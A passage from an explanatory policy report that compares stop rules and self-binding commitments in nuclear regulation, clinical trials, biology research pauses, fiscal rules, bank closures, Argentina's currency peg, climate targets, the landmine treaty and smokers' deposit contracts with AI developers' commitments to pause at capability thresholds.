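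NRC staff drafted an order that would have required the Davis-Besse reactor to shut down by 31 December 2001. The anti-nuclear campaign group NIRS reports that the staff had found four of the NRC's five safety principles unmet. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, resisted, and the NRC never issued the order. It let the reactor run until 16 February 2002, 47 days past the December date.

On 7 March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple into the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the reactor's pressure at that spot. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Consultants hired by GAO, which audits for Congress, said the NRC's reasons for allowing the delay "lacked credibility", according to CBS News. The NRC (2004) complained that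 a draft of the GAO report was not balanced.

No accident followed the 47-day delay, and the hole had already been growing for years. The delay still shows how a rule can fail even when an outside regulator has the legal power to enforce it. The reactor would keep running unless the NRC ordered it to stop, which the owner opposed, and the NRC relied on the owner for information. In a 2006 agreement with prosecutors, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running, and agreed to pay $28 million.

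The automatic limits, which still depended on someone measuring the right thing, had not caught the problem either. Davis-Besse's licence prohibited any leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, but nobody had cleaned the lid well enough to see the leak. The total loss of coolant from unknown sources stayed well below the separate limit of one gallon a minute.

### When a clinical trial must stop

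In a clinical trial, researchers give some patients a new drug and others a placebo or an older treatment. If the drug proves clearly better or harmful, continuing the trial would be wrong. But researchers who check the results often and stop as soon as they look good will sometimes stop because of a chance result.

Statisticians measure the evidence with a number called z, the difference between the groups divided by the size of difference that chance would typically produce. If the drug does nothing, a single analysis has a 5% chance of a false alarm, meaning a z above 1.96 or below -1.96. If researchers analyze the data five times as they come in and use the same cutoffs each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

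The O'Brien–Fleming boundary, published in 1979, brings this back to 5% by demanding much stronger evidence early on. With five equally spaced looks, the limit at look k is

z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

The formula includes the square root because an early z is based on less data. Multiplying any z by √(k/5) puts the evidence so far on the scale of the full trial, and the threshold for the result is 2.04 each time the researchers look at the data.

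The table applies the boundary to an invented trial with 1,000 patients, half of them on the drug.

| Look | Patients so far | Limit for z | Chance of passing it at this look if the drug does nothing | Deaths on placebo and on drug | Actual z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 20 and 8 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 400 | 3.23 | 0.13% | 40 and 18 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 600 | 2.63 | 0.8% | 60 and 29 | 3.56 |
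| 4 | 800 | 2.28 | 2.3% | Trial already stopped | |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.04 | 4.1% | Trial already stopped | |

The drug looks effective at the first analysis by the usual standard of 1.96, but the trial continues until the third because the earlier results could too easily be due to chance.

Researchers set the stopping boundary and the schedule of interim analyses before they see any results. In large trials, an independent committee of doctors and statisticians then reviews the data, while the sponsor and the treating doctors usually can't see how the groups compare. The committee's members gain nothing if the drug succeeds. Formally, the committee only advises the sponsor, which makes the final decision, but a sponsor that rejected the advice would have to defend this to regulators and ethics boards.

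Around 1980, a committee was monitoring an American trial of propranolol, a heart drug. The trial's test statistic, z, passed 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, at the second of seven planned looks and stayed above it, but the committee let the trial continue. At the sixth look z reached 2.82, above the stopping limit of 2.23, and the trial stopped about nine months early.

The propranolol trial stopped early because the drug worked, but committees also stop trials when a drug appears harmful. In 1989 the board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended stopping two drugs that many doctors already prescribed to prevent sudden death after a heart attack. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients given either drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo.

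The best-documented cases show that trials can follow their stopping rules, but the evidence on how often they do is incomplete. In a 2005 *JAMA* paper, Victor Montori and colleagues reviewed 143 trials that had stopped early because the treatment appeared beneficial. For 48 of them, it is unclear from the published report whether a stopping rule influenced the decision. Some of these trials may have followed a rule without reporting it, so the 48 can't be counted as violations. The review also covered only trials that stopped early, so it couldn't count those that crossed a stopping boundary and continued.

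### Two pauses among competing biologists

By 1974 biologists had learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. That July, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had better assessed the dangers or found ways to contain them.

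In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions that depended on the danger of each experiment, but kept a ban on the riskiest ones. No confirmed breach of the pause came to light. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the precautions into rules for the scientists it paid.

The second pause concerned H5N1 bird flu. Teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin had altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 January 2012, 39 researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They ended the pause on 23 January 2013, after 369 days, but only in countries that had decided on the conditions for the research. Scientists with American funding had to wait longer because the US government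 had not finished its rules.

Neither pause included penalties, but several things made them easier to keep. The people asking others to stop were leaders in the field and were stopping their own work too. Berg had already postponed an experiment after a colleague objected. The pauses were also narrow, so most scientists who took part could do other research in the meantime. The flu teams had already completed and written up their main experiments, so they gave up less than the length of their pause suggests.

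Scientists also had little to gain by breaking the pause. Biologists get credit for discoveries by publishing them, and a paper about a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation to journals, colleagues and funders. Anyone who kept the result secret would have gained almost nothing from it.

This restraint seems to have become much harder to maintain once the research could lead to a valuable commercial product. In 1977 it emerged that researchers in San Francisco, who were racing others to copy the gene for insulin, had used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it as safe. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. The original experiment probably wasn't dangerous.

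The flu pause did not settle the question that prompted it either. From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government halted funding for research that might make certain viruses more dangerous. Scientists with other funding could continue.

### Why some of these rules held, and how AI differs

| Rule | Who could let the work continue | How a breach would come to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
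| Go around from an unstable approach | The crew | Often only if the aircraft exceeded several limits | Crews usually landed |
| Shuttle launch constraint | The manager who had imposed it | The record did not reach senior managers | Waived every time |
| Davis-Besse inspection | The regulator | The regulator knew about the delay | Postponed by 47 days |
| Reactor operating limits | Only the regulator, by granting relief | Required reports and inspections | Shutdowns are routine |
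| Trial stopping boundary | The sponsor, after an independent committee's advice | Through the committee | Held in the best-known cases |
| Biology pauses | Each scientist | Publication | No confirmed breach |

Precise wording wasn't enough to make people follow a rule. Pilots ignore the limits on an approach, which are numbers any pilot can read, while scientists respected Berg's letter, which left plenty of room for interpretation. Asking little of people wasn't enough either, since going around usually takes only minutes. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a clear threshold and a modest sacrifice will be enough in AI.

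Independence mattered more. The trial committee sees the results before the people who would profit from them do, and it loses nothing by stopping the trial. Mulloy, by contrast, was responsible for getting the boosters ready to fly, and AI executives are in much the same position. Embedded evaluators differ from a trial committee because the company sees the data first and can continue without their advice.

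The rules that held also made stopping the default. A reactor that exceeds a limit must shut down unless the regulator grants relief, whereas Davis-Besse could keep running until someone ordered it to stop. Most promises by AI developers likewise let work continue until someone decides to stop it, although OpenAI's proposed safety documentation for training runs would make stopping the default.

False alarms are a harder problem for AI. Before a trial begins, statisticians can calculate that the O'Brien–Fleming boundary has a 5% chance of stopping it wrongly. Nobody can calculate this for a threshold on an AI model's biological or cyber abilities, because there are few comparable models and no catastrophes to learn from. If a developer treats several models as dangerous and nothing goes wrong, its staff may come to think the threshold is too strict, as pilots think of theirs. They may be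 right, but an uneventful release is weak evidence of that when the feared disaster is rare.

Secrecy is also a bigger problem for AI than for biology, because a developer can benefit from a model it never publishes. It could use a forbidden model to write code or design its successor, and outsiders might see only better products a few months later. AI developers would need inspections to get the protection against hidden violations that biologists got, with almost no extra effort, from their habit of publishing.

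Like the biology pauses, the 2026 AI pauses were short or narrow. Frontier developers are also few enough for their leaders to meet in one room, as the biologists did. But the biologists weren't defending products already on sale, and many of them depended on the same public funder, the NIH, which could make a voluntary pause a condition of its grants. The closest equivalents in AI are the few companies that supply chips and computing power. They could refuse to supply a developer that broke an agreed pause, but unlike the NIH, they would lose money.

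## Self-binding by governments, companies and individuals

AI developers write their own stop rules, whereas pilots and reactor operators mostly work under rules that other people wrote. Governments, companies and individuals that bound themselves and later wanted to drop the commitment are therefore a closer comparison in some ways. Some of them got out of their commitments far too easily. Argentina, by contrast, kept its promise for so long that breaking it was a disaster.

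### Automatic budget cuts that never happen

In 2010 the US Congress passed the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act to stop itself from raising the deficit with new tax cuts or benefits. The president's budget office records the cost of new laws on two scorecards, one averaged over five years and the other over ten. If either scorecard shows a net cost for the budget year when Congress finishes its session, the president has 14 days to order across-the-board cuts in benefit programmes. Some large programmes, such as Social Security, are exempt.

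No president has ever ordered the cuts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026). The stop condition looks strong because its trigger is a number and nobody in Congress has to vote for the cuts. But between 2010 and 2025, Congress left some or all of the effects of 82 measures off the scorecards and passed five laws that reset the balances to zero. The first of the five, in 2018, wiped out a net saving. In total, Congress kept $12.07 trillion off the five-year scorecard and $17.07 trillion off the ten-year one.

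In 2025, for example, new laws added about $2.65 trillion to projected deficits over five years, or $529 billion a year. The president would have had to cut that $529 billion from benefit programmes in a single year, but in November Congress set both pay-as-you-go balances to zero in the bill that ended a government shutdown. The Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) therefore showed no debit, and no cuts were required.

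The act has a sensible escape clause for emergencies, but it accounts for only 17% of the money that Congress kept off the five-year scorecard. Congress kept off about 79% by writing exemptions into later laws and wiping the balances. The emergency clause did little good because Congress had these easier ways to avoid its own rule.

The easier way out does have a small drawback. House Budget Committee Democrats point out that a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, can't exempt itself. Congress has to pass a separate law, which usually needs votes from both parties. This hasn't been much of an obstacle because neither party has wanted the cuts, and requiring a second party's consent only helps if that party would sometimes refuse.

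The size of the penalty also made it less credible. The required cuts grow with the overspending, so the worst breaches call for the cuts Congress is least willing to accept. Congress might have accepted a $5 billion cut, but probably not one of $529 billion. The act may still have led lawmakers to find savings for some bills, but this can't be seen in the scorecard totals.

### Europe's deficit limits

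European Union governments added outside supervision. Since the late 1990s they have promised to keep their deficits within 3% of GDP, and their debts below 60% of GDP or falling towards it. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* records whether they met these limits and two others, on spending growth and on the budget balance adjusted for the state of the economy. It treats a deficit of 3.4% as compliant for one year but not for two in a row, and a deficit of 3.6% as non-compliant even for one year.

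On this measure, governments complied in just over half of cases up to the early 2020s, with large and lasting differences between countries. By design, the tracker does not account for the many exceptions that the law allows, so governments did not necessarily break the law in the remaining cases.

Governments have faced little penalty for breaking the EU's deficit limits. In 2003 France and Germany were both over the limit of 3% of GDP, and the EU's finance ministers suspended the proceedings against them. The EU loosened the rules two years later. In 2016 Spain and Portugal faced fines of up to 0.2% of GDP, which the EU then set at zero. The European Commission could identify a breach from outside, but the ministers who voted on the consequences represented governments that might later need the same leniency.

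Under EU rules adopted in 2024, each government commits to its own spending plan for several years. The European Fiscal Board's *The implementation of national medium-term fiscal structural plans* (2026) describes these plans as "commitment devices" and calls for rigorous enforcement. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase* reports that the board believes the Commission relaxed its supervision during the changeover to the new rules.

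Exceptions soon followed. The European Fiscal Board accepted one for military spending in 2025 because it saw a clear emergency. It was less convinced by a later plan for extra spending on the energy transition, worth 0.6% of GDP over 2026–2028, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility*. In a survey for the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026), just over a quarter of national budget watchdogs thought their country was likely to fully meet its 2026 spending target.

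Better design may make governments somewhat more likely to keep their commitments. In 2012, 22 countries agreed to adopt national mechanisms that would automatically trigger budget corrections. Larch, Jankovics and Busse, in *Enforcement of EU Fiscal Rules*, found that countries with better-designed mechanisms complied more often. They also found that countries with more efficient governments complied better, so well-run countries may simply be better at both writing and following rules.

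### Closing failing banks within 90 days

During the 1980s, American regulators often let failing banks stay open in the hope that they would recover. Congress took away much of this discretion in 1991. Under the new law, a bank is critically undercapitalised when its tangible equity, roughly what its owners would have left after it paid its debts, is at most 2% of its assets. Regulators must then generally close it within 90 days. They can take longer only if they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agree and put their reasons in writing. After 270 days they must appoint someone to take over the bank unless they certify that it is viable.

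The rule had its first serious test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, counted 117 banks that became critically undercapitalised between January 2006 and March 2010. Regulators closed 105 of them within 90 days and the other 12 within 91 to 129 days, using the permitted extension. The regulators told the inspectors they found the "bright line" useful.

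So the promise not to wait was kept almost perfectly, but it did much less to protect the fund that pays depositors. The fund's losses equaled 25.0% of the assets of failed banks and thrifts in 2006–2010, compared with 20.6% in 1980–1994. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that all 270 banks that failed after falling below the capital limits cost the fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those at banks that failed without first falling below the limits.

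The comparison with the 1980s is an imperfect test because the later crisis was much more sudden and its losses were still estimates. But supporters of the rule had expected closures to cost far less.

The main problem was that the trigger came too late. A bank's reported equity falls only when it admits that its loans have gone bad. Suppose a bank reports assets of 100 and debts of 98. Its reported equity is 2, so the 90 days begin. If its assets are really worth 85, it is already 13 short of what it owes. The inspectors found that independent valuers had marked down the assets of 190 failed banks by a median of 36%, although these were prices for an immediate sale. Of 108 failed banks the inspectors reviewed, 20 had gone straight from adequate capital or better to the critical level.

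Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated what the delay cost at 433 banks that closed between 2007 and 2014. On their alternative measures of capital, the banks had crossed the 2% line an average of 12 to 18 months before they closed, according to Florida Atlantic University. Closing them earlier could have saved up to $18.5 billion, or 37% of the FDIC's costs, but a stricter trigger might also have closed some banks that would have recovered.

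Regulators often knew a bank was in trouble long before its capital fell. GAO found that over 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for more than a year on average. But in many cases regulators took no enforcement action or waited until the last few days before the capital rules applied. They acted on time when the law left them little choice, but were much less reliable when they could use their judgment. Bank capital is a late warning sign, as are AI benchmarks that show an acceleration months after it happens.

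### Argentina's one-to-one peg

In 1991, after two years of inflation above 1,000%, Argentina fixed its currency to the US dollar by law. The peso was worth one dollar, the central bank had to back the money it issued with foreign reserves, and only Congress could change the rate. By 1994 inflation was below 5%. A weaker promise would probably not have worked as quickly, because Argentina's governments had broken so many earlier promises.

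People believed the promise, so they borrowed in dollars. At the peg, a shopkeeper who earned pesos and owed $10,000 needed 10,000 pesos to repay it. If the peso fell to 3.5 per dollar, he would need 35,000. As more people borrowed this way, a devaluation would ruin more of them, which made it harder for any government to leave the peg.

A recession began in 1998. The dollar was strong, and in January 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, let its currency fall, which made Argentine goods relatively expensive. Because the exchange rate was fixed, wages and prices had to fall instead, and they fell slowly. The government kept the rate fixed for another three years.

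By late 2001 Argentines were emptying their bank accounts. In December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Riots followed, the president resigned, and the country defaulted on its debt. Congress ended the peso's peg to the dollar in January 2002, and the peso lost about 70% of its value by the middle of the year. The economy shrank by 11% in 2002, leaving it about 18% smaller than in 1998, and unemployment passed 20%. The government converted dollar bank loans at one peso to the dollar and dollar deposits at 1.4, so banks and savers took much of the loss.

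A government might put off leaving the peg even when waiting makes things worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving costs 10 now and 3 more for every year of delay, while staying costs 2 a year. Leaving at once costs 10. Leaving after four years costs 30 in total, with 8 for the years of waiting and 22 for the exit. But a government with one year left in office loses only 2 by staying, and its successor bears the cost of the exit.

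Argentina therefore shows that making a promise harder to break does not always make it better. Because leaving the peg was costly, the government kept it through the good years and then delayed leaving when circumstances changed. The International Monetary Fund's evaluation office concluded in 2004 that the fund had supported the country's weak policies for too long.

Some economists blame Argentina's government borrowing more than its currency peg, and others think the promise to keep the peg was too weak. Argentina still had a peso to devalue, so lenders could fear a devaluation and charge higher interest, which deepened the recession. Ecuador replaced its own currency with the dollar in 2000 and has used it ever since. On this view, the worst promise is one that is very damaging to break but that people still expect its maker to break.

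Even so, going further would have left Argentina with the same uncompetitive prices and no way to adjust its exchange rate. The government would have done better to plan an exit while the economy was growing, although governments have little reason to give up a policy that is working. Similarly, an AI developer can decide before any model reaches a threshold what evidence would justify raising that threshold and who would have to agree.

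### Climate targets that disappeared

Companies' climate targets had almost the reverse problem. In 2025 *Nature Climate Change* published a study of 1,041 companies that had set targets to cut their emissions by 2020. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, by Lu, Kim and Jiang, summarises an earlier version. The researchers took the targets from CDP, the main source of companies' emissions disclosures, and looked for a reported outcome for each. They then searched sustainability reports, press releases and news databases to see whether anyone had noticed what happened to the targets.

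Of these companies, 633 reported meeting their targets and 88 (about 9%) failed. The researchers could find no outcome for the other 320 (31%). The true failure rate would be 12% if those 320 failed at the same rate as the others, and 39% if they all failed.

Finnair's 2020 climate target disappeared. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that by that year the airline had set two new targets, to halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

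The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged that the company had fallen short, and 16 of those used words such as "missing". None of the 88 companies issued a press release about its failure. The media covered three of the failures, all at companies that had already admitted them, and did not cover any of the targets that disappeared.

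Missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, trading volumes, environmental ratings, media sentiment or shareholder proposals. Investors may not have noticed the failures, may have expected them, or may not have cared. Announcing a new target, by contrast, brought wide coverage and pleased the agencies that rate companies on environmental and social issues.

Companies therefore got credit for making the promise and faced almost no consequences for breaking it. Such promises remain common. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025 and warns that many of the targets are at risk. AI developers' promises get more scrutiny, partly because there are only about a dozen frameworks to read, but developers have also changed those frameworks many times without announcing it.

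### Leaving the landmine ban

The 1997 landmine treaty bans its members from using, making or stockpiling anti-personnel mines. A country that wants to leave must give its reasons, and it remains bound for another six months. If it is at war when the six months end, it can't leave until the war is over.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice between June and August 2025 that they were leaving the treaty. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They cited the threat from Russia, which has never joined the treaty. They had been willing to join without Russia, but they now saw it as more dangerous. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay.

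None of the five broke its word, since each used an exit it had openly kept from the start. The notice period gave other countries half a year to object or offer help, but none of the five changed its mind. They also couldn't immediately return to their earlier position. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by 2015 and would have to buy or build new ones, which made leaving slower than the legal process alone would have.

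Ukraine couldn't use the same exit because it was at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, and several other members objected that the treaty doesn't allow suspension. The rule against leaving during a war is strict on a country under attack, but its purpose is to keep members bound in the situation the treaty was written for.

An AI policy could require a notice period for amendments that weaken it, and a similar rule could bar the developer from applying the new text to a model already in training. Six months' notice may be too long because the field moves so fast. At ninefold progress a year, a developer that stopped completely for six months would fall behind by a factor of 3. A 60-day period would still give the public time to respond.

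### Smokers who put up their own money

Individuals can bind themselves with a deposit. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested this in the Philippines in their 2010 paper *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. They randomly divided 2,000 smokers into groups and offered one group a savings account that paid no interest. Anyone who signed up deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money to those who passed and gave everyone else's to charity.

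Only 11% of people who received the offer accepted it. After six months, those who had received the offer, including those who declined it, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who had not. The difference persisted in a surprise test at 12 months. If the offer helped only those who accepted, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points (3/0.11). That is a large effect for deposits that averaged about $11 by the end, but it applies only to people willing to make a deposit.

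Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015) found the same reluctance in an American trial. Just under 14% of smokers accepted a programme that required a $150 deposit, while 90% accepted one that only paid rewards. The deposits worked better for people who would have accepted either programme, but the reward programmes helped more people quit because so many more joined.

The deposit contract avoided the main weakness of most promises by AI developers because the smoker couldn't decide whether he had passed, change the test or get his money back on request. A developer could similarly deposit $1 billion with an independent trustee and forfeit it if an outside assessor found that it had trained past a threshold without the required safeguards. The six-week delay in the earlier example would cost about $231 million, not counting any advantage lost to rivals. Even a one-in-three chance of losing the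 deposit would cost $333 million on average, so the developer would do better to wait.

The deposit would have to grow with the company. The smokers added to their accounts over time, and a developer could similarly pay in a share of its revenue each quarter. No frontier developer has announced such a deposit. The trials suggest that few would volunteer, and those that did might be the ones that least needed it.

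### AI stop conditions beside these cases

The bank rule and the smokers' contract had the best compliance or the clearest effect, and in both someone else judged the result. An outside judge wasn't enough in the EU, where the governments that voted on penalties shared an interest in leniency. Embedded evaluators have a milder version of this conflict of interest because they need the developer's consent to stay.

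Rivals matter more to AI developers than to most of the other parties in this section. A regulator can close one bank without worrying that another will become more dangerous, and a smoker who quits doesn't give anyone else an advantage. The landmine treaty is the closest comparison, because the members that left had given up a weapon that a hostile neighbour kept. The treaty's notice period made their withdrawal orderly but didn't prevent it.

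| Commitment | Outside judge | Cost of exit | Notice period | Role of rivals' conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers' stop conditions | Usually none with power to order a stop | Mainly reputation, plus small fines in some states | Usually none | Some policies let a developer continue if rivals are careless | Anthropic removed its pause; OpenAI restricted work on Astra |
| US automatic budget cuts | The budget office keeps score, but Congress can overrule it | A new law, usually with votes from both parties | None | None | No cuts in over 15 years |
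| EU budget rules | The Commission, though ministers vote on penalties | Little so far | None for most exceptions | Governments may spare each other | Compliance in just over half of cases |
| US bank closures | Regulators and the FDIC | Written reasons and both agencies' consent for a delay | None, but extensions have limits | None | On time by the rule, but too late to prevent losses |
| Argentina's peg | None | Mass bankruptcy and a banking crisis | None | Brazil's devaluation made the peg harder to keep | Held for over ten years, then collapsed |
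| Corporate climate targets | None | No measurable penalty | None | No formal role | 9% failed and 31% disappeared |
| Landmine treaty | None that could block a withdrawal | Criticism, and replacing destroyed mines | Six months, longer in wartime | Russia's threat was the main reason for leaving | Five countries left lawfully |
| Smokers' deposits | The bank, using a urine test | The whole deposit | No early exit | None | 3 points more passed the test in the group that received the offer |
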